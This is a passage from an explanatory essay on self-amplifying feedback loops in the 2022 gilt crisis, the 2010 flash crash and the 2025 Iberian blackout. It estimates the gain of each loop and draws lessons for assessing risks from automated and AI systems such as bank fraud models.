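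Pinter and colleagues calculate from this 6.87% discount that LDI selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilts in the days after the mini-budget. They consider 6.87% a conservative estimate because the selling probably lowered the prices of the comparison gilts too. A cruder comparison gives an upper limit of about 73% for the gilts that LDI funds held most heavily. Those gilts fell by 23.0%, while the gilts the funds held least fell by 6.3%, and the limit assumes that forced selling caused the whole difference. The true share is lower because the most heavily held gilts also had longer maturities and would have fallen further anyway.

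If reactions caused half of the fall, the total fall was twice the direct effect, D, and the formula D/(1 − g) gives a gain, g, of 0.5. If reactions caused 73% of the fall, the gain would be 0.73. Pinter and colleagues do not calculate a gain, and the formula assumes that the loop ran until it died out, but the Bank cut this one short. With only one round of reactions, the total would have been D(1 + g), so doubling the direct effect would have required a gain of 1.

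### Why a small fall can force a large sale

The funds reacted so strongly because they were leveraged. For example, a fund with 100 of gilts, 90 of debt and 10 of equity might have a response rule of keeping its leverage at 10. If gilts lose 1%, its holdings are worth 99 and its equity is 9. That equity supports only 90 of gilts, so the fund sells 9, or about 9% of its holdings, and repays debt with the money. The sale is much larger than the fall because the whole loss comes out of the fund's small equity.

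More generally, a fund that keeps its leverage at L sells about (L − 1)% of its holdings for every 1% fall in price. If selling 1% of the holdings lowers the price by λ%, each fall leads to another that is (L − 1)λ times as large. So

g ≈ (L − 1)λ

| Leverage L | Price impact λ | Gain g | Total fall after an initial 1% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
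| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% |

In the second row, the fund has sold about 60% of its gilts by the time the price settles. If λ were slightly above 0.11, the gain would exceed 1. λ depends on the rest of the market, because a sale lowers the price less when many other investors are willing to buy.

The LDI funds of 2022 borrowed much less than this. Pinter and colleagues put the sector's leverage at 1.9 at the start of September, just under 2.4 before the mini-budget and about 2.8 at its peak. At 2.4, a strict rule would have required them to sell 1.4% of their holdings for each 1% fall in prices. The funds sold about £7.6 billion of gilts in the five days before the Bank stepped in, roughly 3% of what they held. That was far less than the rule would have required, which is one reason their leverage rose.

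But each sale moved the price much more than in the worked example. A discount of nearly 7% after sales of about 3% implies a λ above 2, which would have given funds that followed the strict rule a gain of about 3. The estimate of λ is crude, because pension schemes were also selling and buyers may have held back because they expected more sales. But λ would have to be less than a third of the estimate to bring the gain below 1. The £50 billion of sales the Bank feared on the Monday would have brought the funds much closer to the strict rule.

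### Older theories of the same loop

Economists had described such loops long before 2022. *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework* (Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, 1999) gives the best-known account of one, the financial accelerator. Lenders can't fully observe what borrowers do with the money they borrow, so they charge more to firms with little of their own wealth at stake. In a downturn, firms lose wealth, so borrowing costs them more and they invest less. This deepens the downturn and reduces their wealth further. The loop works through the cost of credit and doesn't require forced sales.

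The gilt crisis more closely resembles the model in Kiyotaki and Moore's *Credit Cycles* (1997), where farmers use land both to grow crops and as collateral for loans. LDI funds similarly used gilts as both an investment and collateral. In the model, a bad season leaves the farmers with less money, so they buy less land and its price falls. They can then borrow less against the land they already own, so they buy even less. Because buyers expect demand to stay low for several seasons, the price immediately drops by more than one bad season would justify.

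*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) distinguishes two spirals that often occur together. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' equity and force them to sell, as in the worked example. In a margin spiral, lenders respond to turbulent prices by demanding more collateral for each pound they lend, which lowers borrowers' maximum leverage. If lenders reduced the example fund's maximum leverage from 10 to 8, it would have to shrink from 100 to 80 even if the price had not moved. The Bank's accounts of 2022 mostly describe a loss spiral, in which falling gilt prices led to collateral calls.

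*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) distinguishes shocks from outside a system from endogenous risk, which the system generates and amplifies itself. Its first example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently on its opening day in 2000. If pedestrians walked independently, the chance of a thousand of them falling into step would be close to zero. But when the bridge moved, they all adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed it further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then increased sharply with ten more.

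Many banks measure risk with value-at-risk models, which use past prices to estimate how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. When the estimate exceeds a limit, the bank sells. If many banks own similar assets and use similar models, they sell together, prices swing more, and the estimates rise again. Widespread use of a risk model therefore changes the risk it measures. Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk management to roulette, where bets have no effect on the wheel, and argue that a market in crisis is more like poker, where the outcome depends on what other players do.

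The American stock market crash of 1987 shows that the institutions following a rule can be a small part of the market. About $100 billion, or 3% of the market's value, was in formal programmes that sold shares as prices fell. Danielsson and Shin think informal versions of the strategy added to the selling. Shares fell by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash, and under their formulas, the programmes should have sold about $12 billion of shares. They had sold only $4 billion, so much of the selling was still to come when the market opened on Monday 19 October.

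### Why the money arrived too late

The pension schemes had enough money to rescue their funds. Pinter and colleagues find that even at the height of the crisis, the LDI funds' debt was at most 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes. Much of the schemes' wealth was in assets that are normally easy to sell. But the assets had to be sold and the cash sent to the funds, and in some schemes the trustees first had to approve the transfer. Some custodian banks handling the transactions processed them manually and fell behind.

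The delay was worst in pooled funds, each of which typically manages money for more than 20 smaller schemes. Breeden (2022), a Bank of England official, says in the speech *Risks from leverage* that investors in these funds usually had a week to send money, and sometimes two. Investors also had a reason to wait, because they could hope that others would pay first and they were not liable for the fund's debts if it failed. Pooled funds made up only 10–15% of the LDI market, but Pinter and colleagues find that the share of gilts these funds sold was about 13 percentage points higher than the share single-client funds sold.

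Hedge funds could have reduced the fall in gilt prices by buying early. They had bet about £200 billion on lower prices, so they were profiting from the crisis. They bought some gilts on the Monday and Tuesday, but 44% of their purchases in the two weeks after the mini-budget came in the few hours before the Bank's announcement. Pinter and colleagues suspect that they were trying to buy at the lowest price, perhaps because they expected the Bank to act, though the trading records can't prove a motive. An assessor who knew only that such buyers existed would have overestimated how quickly they would buy.

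### Why tests of single funds missed the loop

In 2018, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most heavily could meet collateral calls if interest rates suddenly rose by up to 100 basis points. Cunliffe says that other tests also assumed a sudden rise of at most 100 basis points. In 2022, the 30-year yield rose by 160 basis points in a few days. One conclusion is that the tests were too mild.

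However, if forced selling caused half of the move, the original shock was only about 80 basis points. The tests allowed for a shock of that size, but they left out the further rise from funds selling together. The 80 basis points figure is rough, because the share caused by forced selling is an estimate and prices and yields do not move in exact proportion. It still suggests that a test can use a severe enough shock and fail because it leaves out how funds react.

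A manager testing one small fund can reasonably treat the yield as given, since that fund's own sales hardly affect it. The assumption becomes a mistake when hundreds of funds make it. In its 2022 report, the Bank of England criticised firms' internal stress tests for ignoring how other investors would respond at the same time. Danielsson and Shin had similarly criticised financial regulation 20 years earlier for looking at each institution separately.

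The Bank had also warned about LDI borrowing in 2018, so it knew of the danger in general terms, but it had no estimate of how much forced selling would amplify a fall in bond prices. Breeden says that the authorities had only a partial view of the debts of investors outside the banking system. Most LDI funds were based abroad, and several regulators shared responsibility for the funds, their managers and the pension schemes. The Bank has since run a system-wide stress test that includes how firms react to one another.

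### What regulators changed

In March 2023, the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points. The Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) divides this into 170 basis points for a severe market-wide shock and 80 for the risks of a fund's own assets. The 170 basis points are a five-day rise that staff would expect about once in 100 years. Staff note that this is similar in size to the rise of September 2022, so it already includes some amplification from forced selling.

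A fund with enough spare cash doesn't have to sell when prices first fall, so the gain stays close to zero until this buffer runs out. After that, falling prices can again force sales that push prices down further. The committee also expected pension schemes to deliver collateral within five days, and said that slower schemes and funds should be able to withstand larger shocks. The Pensions Regulator (2024) reports that it issued guidance within a month of the recommendation.

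Breeden calls poorly managed leverage the root cause of the crisis. Pinter and colleagues think that leverage was probably not the core problem and that faster transfers between schemes and funds would do more to prevent another crisis. They point out that life insurers had similar assets but kept their debts on their own balance sheets, and came under much less stress. This comparison is good evidence that slow transfers mattered, though lower leverage would have given the schemes more time to make them. Pinter and colleagues accept that other measures are useful while schemes improve their procedures.

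Yields spiked again in 2023. According to City AM's *LDI funds withstanding pressure in gilt market*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said that the new standard was working broadly as intended and that funds had started raising money much earlier than before. The Bank has since turned its attention to other borrowers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that the gilt market has functioned well but hedge funds' leverage is high by historical standards. It adds that hedge funds contributed to a recent rise in French government bond yields by cutting their debts.

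The Bank of England is considering minimum collateral requirements for repo loans and plans to set out its preferred measures in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market*, 2026). A minimum could weaken a margin spiral, because lenders who already hold enough collateral have less reason to demand more in a crisis.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

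The gilt loop was unusually easy to measure. Prices were public, and LDI funds' prospectuses usually stated a minimum equity cushion, often 5–10% of assets, so researchers could know part of the response rule in advance. Most reactions to AI failures leave no such record. Nobody publishes a daily count of wrongly frozen bank accounts, and a decision to tighten a fraud model may appear only in a manager's email. To repeat the comparison of similar gilts, a researcher would need several similar banks that received the same faulty update and reacted differently.

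A market price also links institutions more tightly than most AI failures do. When one fund sells gilts, every other fund's gilts lose value immediately, whereas customers of other banks may notice nothing when one bank's fraud model freezes the wrong accounts. A gain of 0.5 in the gilt market therefore does not reliably indicate the gain at a bank with a faulty model, which could be much lower. However, the Bank of England could offer to buy £65 billion of gilts at a few hours' notice, while no institution can supply trained call-centre staff that quickly.

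Dividing the gain into two parts is still useful for AI. For a gilt fund, the parts are how much it sells when the price falls and how far each sale lowers the price. At a bank with a faulty fraud model, an assessor would ask how far the bank tightens the model after a given number of wrongful freezes, and how many more innocent customers each tightening affects. The bank can estimate the number of customers affected before any failure by running stricter versions of the model on old transactions. How far the bank would tighten the model is harder to predict from written policy alone, since LDI funds sold much less at first than a fixed leverage rule implied. The assessor should therefore also ask what the bank did the last time its fraud losses rose.

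## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index of large companies lost about 9% of its value. The gilt crisis, by contrast, built up over several days, so fund managers had time to warn the Bank of England about the sales they would have to make. The gilt loop depended on borrowing, while the loop behind the 2010 crash depended on a program that sold faster when trading was heavy and whose own sales helped to make it heavy.

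### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash together. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the joint report's main findings and add their own analysis of trading in the E-mini market, where the regulators think the crash began. An E-mini is a futures contract that pays out according to the S&P 500 index, so its price rises and falls with the stock market.

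| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 of them, for $1.9 billion, as prices fall rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and E-mini prices steady, then rise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
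| 3:08 | E-minis are back almost to where they were before the drop |

A mutual fund company placed the order to protect shares it owned. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Reuters identified the company as Waddell & Reed, which said its managers had feared the European debt crisis would spread to the United States. They used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded across the market in the previous minute. The program had no price or time limit.

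At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors, arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which moved part of the selling into the stock market. The high-frequency traders used programs that buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up 29% of the day's trading volume but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they had to sell most of what they bought almost at once. With few other buyers left, they sold to one another. The joint report calls this a "hot-potato" effect, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

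Each resale added to the volume, and the program sold more contracts in response. Its designers had used volume as a guide to liquidity, which is how much investors can sell without moving the price far. This usually works because a busy market tends to have many buyers. By 2:45, volume was very high, but the waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At its average pace, the program alone would have used up those buy orders in under half a minute.

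The pause came from a circuit breaker that the exchange called stop logic. It halted trading if a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move the price by more than six index points at once. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody could trade. The market then reopened with an auction. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return.

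Many individual shares kept falling after E-minis had begun to recover. Small investors had often left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level, and these reached a market with few buyers. Some of the remaining offers to buy were stub quotes, prices as low as a cent that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them.

### How much the order could speed itself up

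Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the following minute, counting the original sale. The program then sells another 0.09m contracts, so

g = 0.09m

Here g measures extra selling rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same as before.

| Times each contract trades (m) | Gain g | Order's pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 times |
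| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 times |

The true gain was probably below 1. To reach 1, each of the order's contracts would have had to trade about 11 times. Those trades would have made up nearly all the trading in the market, but other investors were trading heavily too.

In the three days before the crash, about 5,900 E-minis changed hands per minute on average. At that pace, the order would have taken over two hours. According to CME Group, it took about 20 minutes, so the market was trading at roughly seven times its usual pace. The resales explain only part of the increase, because the day was already turbulent before the order began.

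If the managers had told the program to sell a fixed number of contracts each minute, this loop would not have existed. A price limit would have left the loop in place but stopped the selling once prices fell below the limit.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected to the attention the order received, saying the order made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and 1.3% of the day's volume. But share of volume is a poor measure of the order's influence, because every resale of its contracts makes that share smaller. A better measure is how many more contracts long-term investors wanted to sell than to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues put this gap at 33,944 contracts during the fall, close to the 35,000 or so the order sold. Without the order, long-term buyers and sellers would have been nearly in balance, although some of the buyers may have bought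 only because prices had dropped.

CME Group's other objection, that more than half of the order went through while prices were rising, is harder to answer. The program sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, faster than it had sold while prices were falling. So the order explains the crash only if we can also explain why buyers left and then came back.

Part of the explanation is that the order was much too big for the traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers. High-frequency traders and ordinary market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues also compared these traders' holdings with prices second by second to test whether their behaviour changed. The relationship between holdings and prices changed for market makers during the fall, but high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days.

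Despite that finding, high-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while prices fell further. In a December 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders' reactions appeared to have exacerbated the fall. They avoided causal claims in the final paper because prices and holdings affect each other. But a trading habit that does little damage in a calm market can do a lot when few buyers remain.

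Eric Hunsader, head of the data company Nanex, blamed a single fast trader instead. He told Euromoney that this trader had bought 3,000 of the fund company's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up every visible buy order. If he is right, the fund company's order supplied the contracts, but another trader's program caused the immediate damage.

In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen offer what they describe as suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down just before the crash, leaving the order to rely on buyers of E-minis alone. At one point, E-minis were on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Traders would normally have profited from this gap until it closed. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the seller,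 itself a possible cause of the crash, lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at such low prices, or about 2% to 6% of the order's value.

In 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. Prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of carrying them out. Large fake sell orders can make other traders expect prices to fall and sell first. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*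 (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Sarao's guilty plea to spoofing is weak evidence about what caused the crash, since spoofing is illegal whether or not prices collapse. Some economists who examined the full record of E-mini orders think it highly unlikely that his orders caused it, and Yueshen describes the cause as unknown. But the proposed explanations are mostly compatible. Fake orders could have made buyers nervous before a large order arrived, and a breakdown in arbitrage could have left that order with too few buyers. The explanations differ on how much each factor contributed, and one crash provides too little data to settle that.

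### Halts for individual shares

After the crash, CME Group urged regulators to adopt pauses like its own in every American stock market. In 2012 the SEC approved a system called limit up-limit down, which sets a band for each share or fund around its average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody may trade outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share or fund stops for five minutes. A separate circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

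The bands prevent trades like the worst of 2010, when a share could drop 60% in a moment because a stop-loss order was executed against a stub quote. The pause also gives people time to notice that a price makes no sense. But it removes a price that other traders may be using to value something else.

This mattered on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling around the world. Many of the affected investments were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and are traded like a share. Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but to do this they need to know what the holdings are worth.

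By 9:35 on 24 August 2015, five minutes after the market opened, the New York Stock Exchange had started trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC staff summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The exchange's opening process was partly manual and slowed down on volatile days. Meanwhile, the quantity of ETF shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price was more than 90% below normal. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the missing share prices sent ETF prices into rapid declines, which set off 1,278 trading halts.

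Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that ETFs accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 327 affected funds, so a typical one stopped several times. Each halt left traders with one fewer current price. Traders who had been using the halted fund to value or offset a position in a similar fund would have had reason to trade less or demand a wider margin for error. With fewer traders willing to buy, the similar fund was more likely to hit its own price band and stop too.

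Three funds that track the S&P 500 give some idea of how large this effect might be. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares their spreads, the gaps between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept. In two of the funds, spreads were about six times their usual width. Trading in the third fund halted twice, and between the halts its spreads reached more than 250 times their average. All three held nearly the same shares, so the news about China can't explain the difference.

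The halts may not explain all of it either. Something had already gone wrong in the third fund before its first halt, and the consultants who did the analysis for the SEC call their work exploratory. InvestmentNews also notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was extremely volatile, although its shares trade on an exchange that opened electronically at 9:30. The evidence that halts fed the loop is therefore only suggestive, but it is stronger for the late openings, which came before most of the halts.

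The market-wide circuit breaker never tripped because its trigger used the official S&P 500 index, which still included Friday's closing prices for companies that had not opened in New York. The index fell by only 5.2%. At live prices, the shares in SPY had lost 8%, which would probably have been enough to stop the whole market. The missing prices also helped to set off hundreds of smaller halts.

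A circuit breaker can weaken a feedback loop in one share while amplifying another among the funds that hold it. The five-second pause in 2010 worked better partly because it was so short and covered the market that other traders looked to for prices. Short pauses aren't always best, however. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program but would hardly help a pension fund whose trustees must approve a transfer.

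Sudden crashes have continued in other markets. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a sharp move in American government bonds on 15 October 2014. When sterling plunged on 7 October 2016, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, described it as the latest in a series of such events across fast electronic markets. These later cases make the 2010 crash harder to dismiss as a freak accident, though they don't establish who caused it.

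### Why testing each program would not have been enough

According to the official account, the 2010 crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. The selling program followed its instructions, the high-frequency traders behaved as usual, and CME Group says its safeguards worked as designed. Engineers checking each program against its specification could have passed them all.

Testing the selling program on recorded data would not have helped much. In a recording of an earlier day, the volume stays the same however much the program sells, so the gain is always zero. To find the loop, engineers would have needed a simulated market in which other traders could buy the contracts and sell them again, and they would have needed to know roughly how those traders behaved. CME Group points out that other traders didn't know how large the order was, and the fund company could hardly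 have known what was in those traders' programs.

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. A more capable AI system might have detected that prices were collapsing, but it could still misinterpret a signal that its own actions had changed. Suppose a bank's fraud model treats repeated attempts to make a payment as a sign of theft. When it wrongly blocks a customer, the customer tries again, and the second attempt makes the account look more suspicious. Running the model on old transactions would show how many customers it blocks at first, but not how many of them would try again, because the customers in those records were reacting to a different model.

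An assessor can look for such loops by listing the signals a system uses and checking which of them its own decisions could change. The halts of 2015 suggest a similar check for any emergency stop, including the circuit breakers that some people propose for AI trading agents. If a bank switches off a faulty fraud model, payment companies that rely on the model's approvals may have to stop as well, so the bank should identify those companies in advance.

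## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. More than 50 million people had no power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. As in the flash crash, automatic equipment reacted to a signal that its own reactions were changing. The signal was voltage, and the equipment disconnected power plants when voltage got too high.

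ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage. The panel's explanation does not involve AI, but instruments recorded the loop almost second by second.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage drives current through a wire, much as pressure drives water through a pipe. Spain's main grid runs at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Excess voltage can damage equipment, so plants and transformers have protection that disconnects them above a set level.

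Grids use alternating current, which constantly reverses direction. Some equipment stores a little energy in each cycle and returns it a moment later, a back-and-forth flow that engineers call reactive power. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little load, so voltage tends to rise when the grid is lightly loaded. Operators can then have power plants absorb more reactive power, or switch on shunt reactors, which are large coils built to absorb it.

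Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a plant produces 100 megawatts (MW) and absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 megavars, and the voltage rises. If it disconnects, it absorbs none. A plant that responded to voltage would absorb more as voltage rose, but Spain did not yet require this of renewable plants. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, the grid operator had noticed the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

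### How the voltage ran away

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines, among other measures. These steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, but at 12:32 it was still below 420 kV.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
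| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 0.5 gigawatts (GW) and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 0.355 GW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 0.727 GW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 0.928 GW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
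| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that a total of more than 2.5 GW of generation was lost in about 78 seconds. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. When small rooftop solar systems switched off, the homes beneath them drew more power from the local grid, which changed the flows on the main lines and raised the voltage further.

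If the three large disconnections count as rounds of a loop, the gain (g) was about 2.0 between the first and second and 1.3 between the second and third. The time between rounds also fell from 19 seconds to about one second. These ratios are crude, because smaller plants were dropping out at the same time and some of the later disconnections might have happened anyway. But a gain above 1 fits the outcome, which was the loss of all demand, 25.6 GW in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

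Spain and Portugal both had automatic systems to cut off some customers when generation was lost and the grid's frequency fell, bringing supply and demand back into balance. These systems worked as designed, but they do not correct excess voltage, and cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines further, which tends to raise voltage. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the two countries synchronised with the rest of the European grid either.

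Absorbing more reactive power would have prevented the blackout. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage, and had to switch them back on by hand. The reactors had enough capacity to help damp the feedback loop, but it ran in seconds, too fast for manual switching.

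### Why the plants disconnected so early

Each disconnection made sense for the plant's owner, who would have paid for a damaged transformer but borne only a tiny share of the cost of a blackout. The rules also left little margin between the grid's permitted voltage and the level at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Portugal's operating limit was 420 kV.

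Some plants disconnected well before they had to. Modern Power Systems reports that when the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kV. The transformer's protection was measuring the 220 kV side, where the voltage had risen too far. Other plants had voltage limits set below the legal minimum, or disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. According to EPRI, an American research institute, many renewable plants also shared a substation owned by another company, so protection there could disconnect them all together.

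An assessor who relied on the response rules in the official grid code would therefore have underestimated the gain, while one who assumed a strict leverage rule in the gilt crisis would have overestimated it. Investigators could not recover all the real settings even after the blackout. pv magazine reports that several owners told the panel they had no fault records, and that local network companies had no production data for most rooftop solar.

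Europe's official scale for grid incidents would not have flagged the excess voltage either, because it counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. An extract from the panel's report in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026) shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds before it collapsed.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel did not try to assign liability, and the parties disagree about what its findings imply. The Spanish government's committee reported in June 2025 and found no single culprit. WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout* summarises the committee's explanation as a cascade involving unstable voltage, power swings and inadequate control of reactive power.

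Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, is more definite, saying in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) that it "did not fail". It points to at least nine incorrect disconnections while the main grid's voltage was within limits. It also says that several conventional power plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which raising those plants' absorption prevented the blackout. ENTSO-E notes that plants faced no financial penalty for falling short.

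The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica's planning. Marina Serrano, president of their association AELEC, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that Red Eléctrica had fewer conventional plants running on the day of the blackout than on any other day of the year (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The day before, it had decided that it needed ten for safe operation. When one became unavailable, it went ahead with nine, although others in the same area could have replaced it. By 12:33, the conventional plants running in the south could absorb only as much extra reactive power as three shunt reactors, while Red Eléctrica had up to 18 reactors there.

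These accounts are mostly compatible. The extra absorption could have come from plants that met their obligations, from a tenth plant or from reactors switched on earlier, so each side can truthfully say that the other might have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica's stronger claim, that no action of its own led to the collapse, is harder to reconcile with the panel's findings about the manual reactors and the effect of calming the swings. Its best defence is that it calmed them according to a protocol agreed with the French operator. That is a good argument against blaming it, but following the protocol could still have raised the voltage.

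In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and, by Ara's count, 19 over power plants (*Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*, 2026). It later opened more. The CNMC (2026) says that the suspected breaches do not in themselves show that a company caused the blackout. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first penalties the regulator has calculated are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000.

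### Two models of collapsing networks

Physicists have built simple models of how failures spread through infrastructure. In 2002, Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled load redistribution, in which the work of a failed part moves to the parts that remain. Each node in the network, such as a power station or an internet router, carries a load L and has the capacity

C = (1 + α)L

where α is its spare margin. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the calculation repeats until no node is overloaded.

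The simplest case is n identical lines that share a load equally. If one fails, each of the others must carry n/(n − 1) times its old load, so they survive only if

α ≥ 1/(n − 1)

With three lines, the margin has to be at least 50%. At 40%, the loss of one line takes down the other two. With eleven lines, a margin of 10% is enough. Motter and Lai found that networks are most fragile when a few nodes carry much of the load. Losing a typical node in such a network usually does little damage, but losing one of the busiest can bring down a large part of it.

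In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Each node has a partner in the other network. The node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main surviving part of its own network. Failures can therefore pass back and forth between the networks, as they did in the Italian blackout of 2003.

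Suppose the nodes are linked at random, with an average of k links each, and an accident leaves a share p of them intact. Let P be the share that still works at the end. The chance that a node has no link to the working part is e^(−kP), so for a network on its own

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

In the linked pair, a node has to be connected in both networks, so the bracket is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

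With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes destroyed by the accident | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and would not disappear until the accident destroyed 75% of its nodes. The linked pair still appears to work at 38% but collapses completely at 39%. Testing each network separately would therefore greatly overstate how much damage they can survive together. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected nodes, which protect a single network against random damage, make linked networks more vulnerable, because a hub can depend on a node in the other network that has very few links.

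Both models leave out much of what happened in Spain. In Motter and Lai's model, nodes fail when they carry too much, so the falling load on the Spanish lines, which were carrying too little, would have made failure less likely. Neither model includes voltage or time, so a reactor that takes minutes to connect is no different from one that responds at once. Buldyrev and colleagues also assume that a node fails as soon as its partner does, but many control centres have batteries. If enough nodes can keep working without their partners, the collapse is gradual instead of sudden. The models are good evidence that abrupt collapse is possible, but they can't be used to calculate a particular grid's gain without its protection settings.

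### Data centres that leave together

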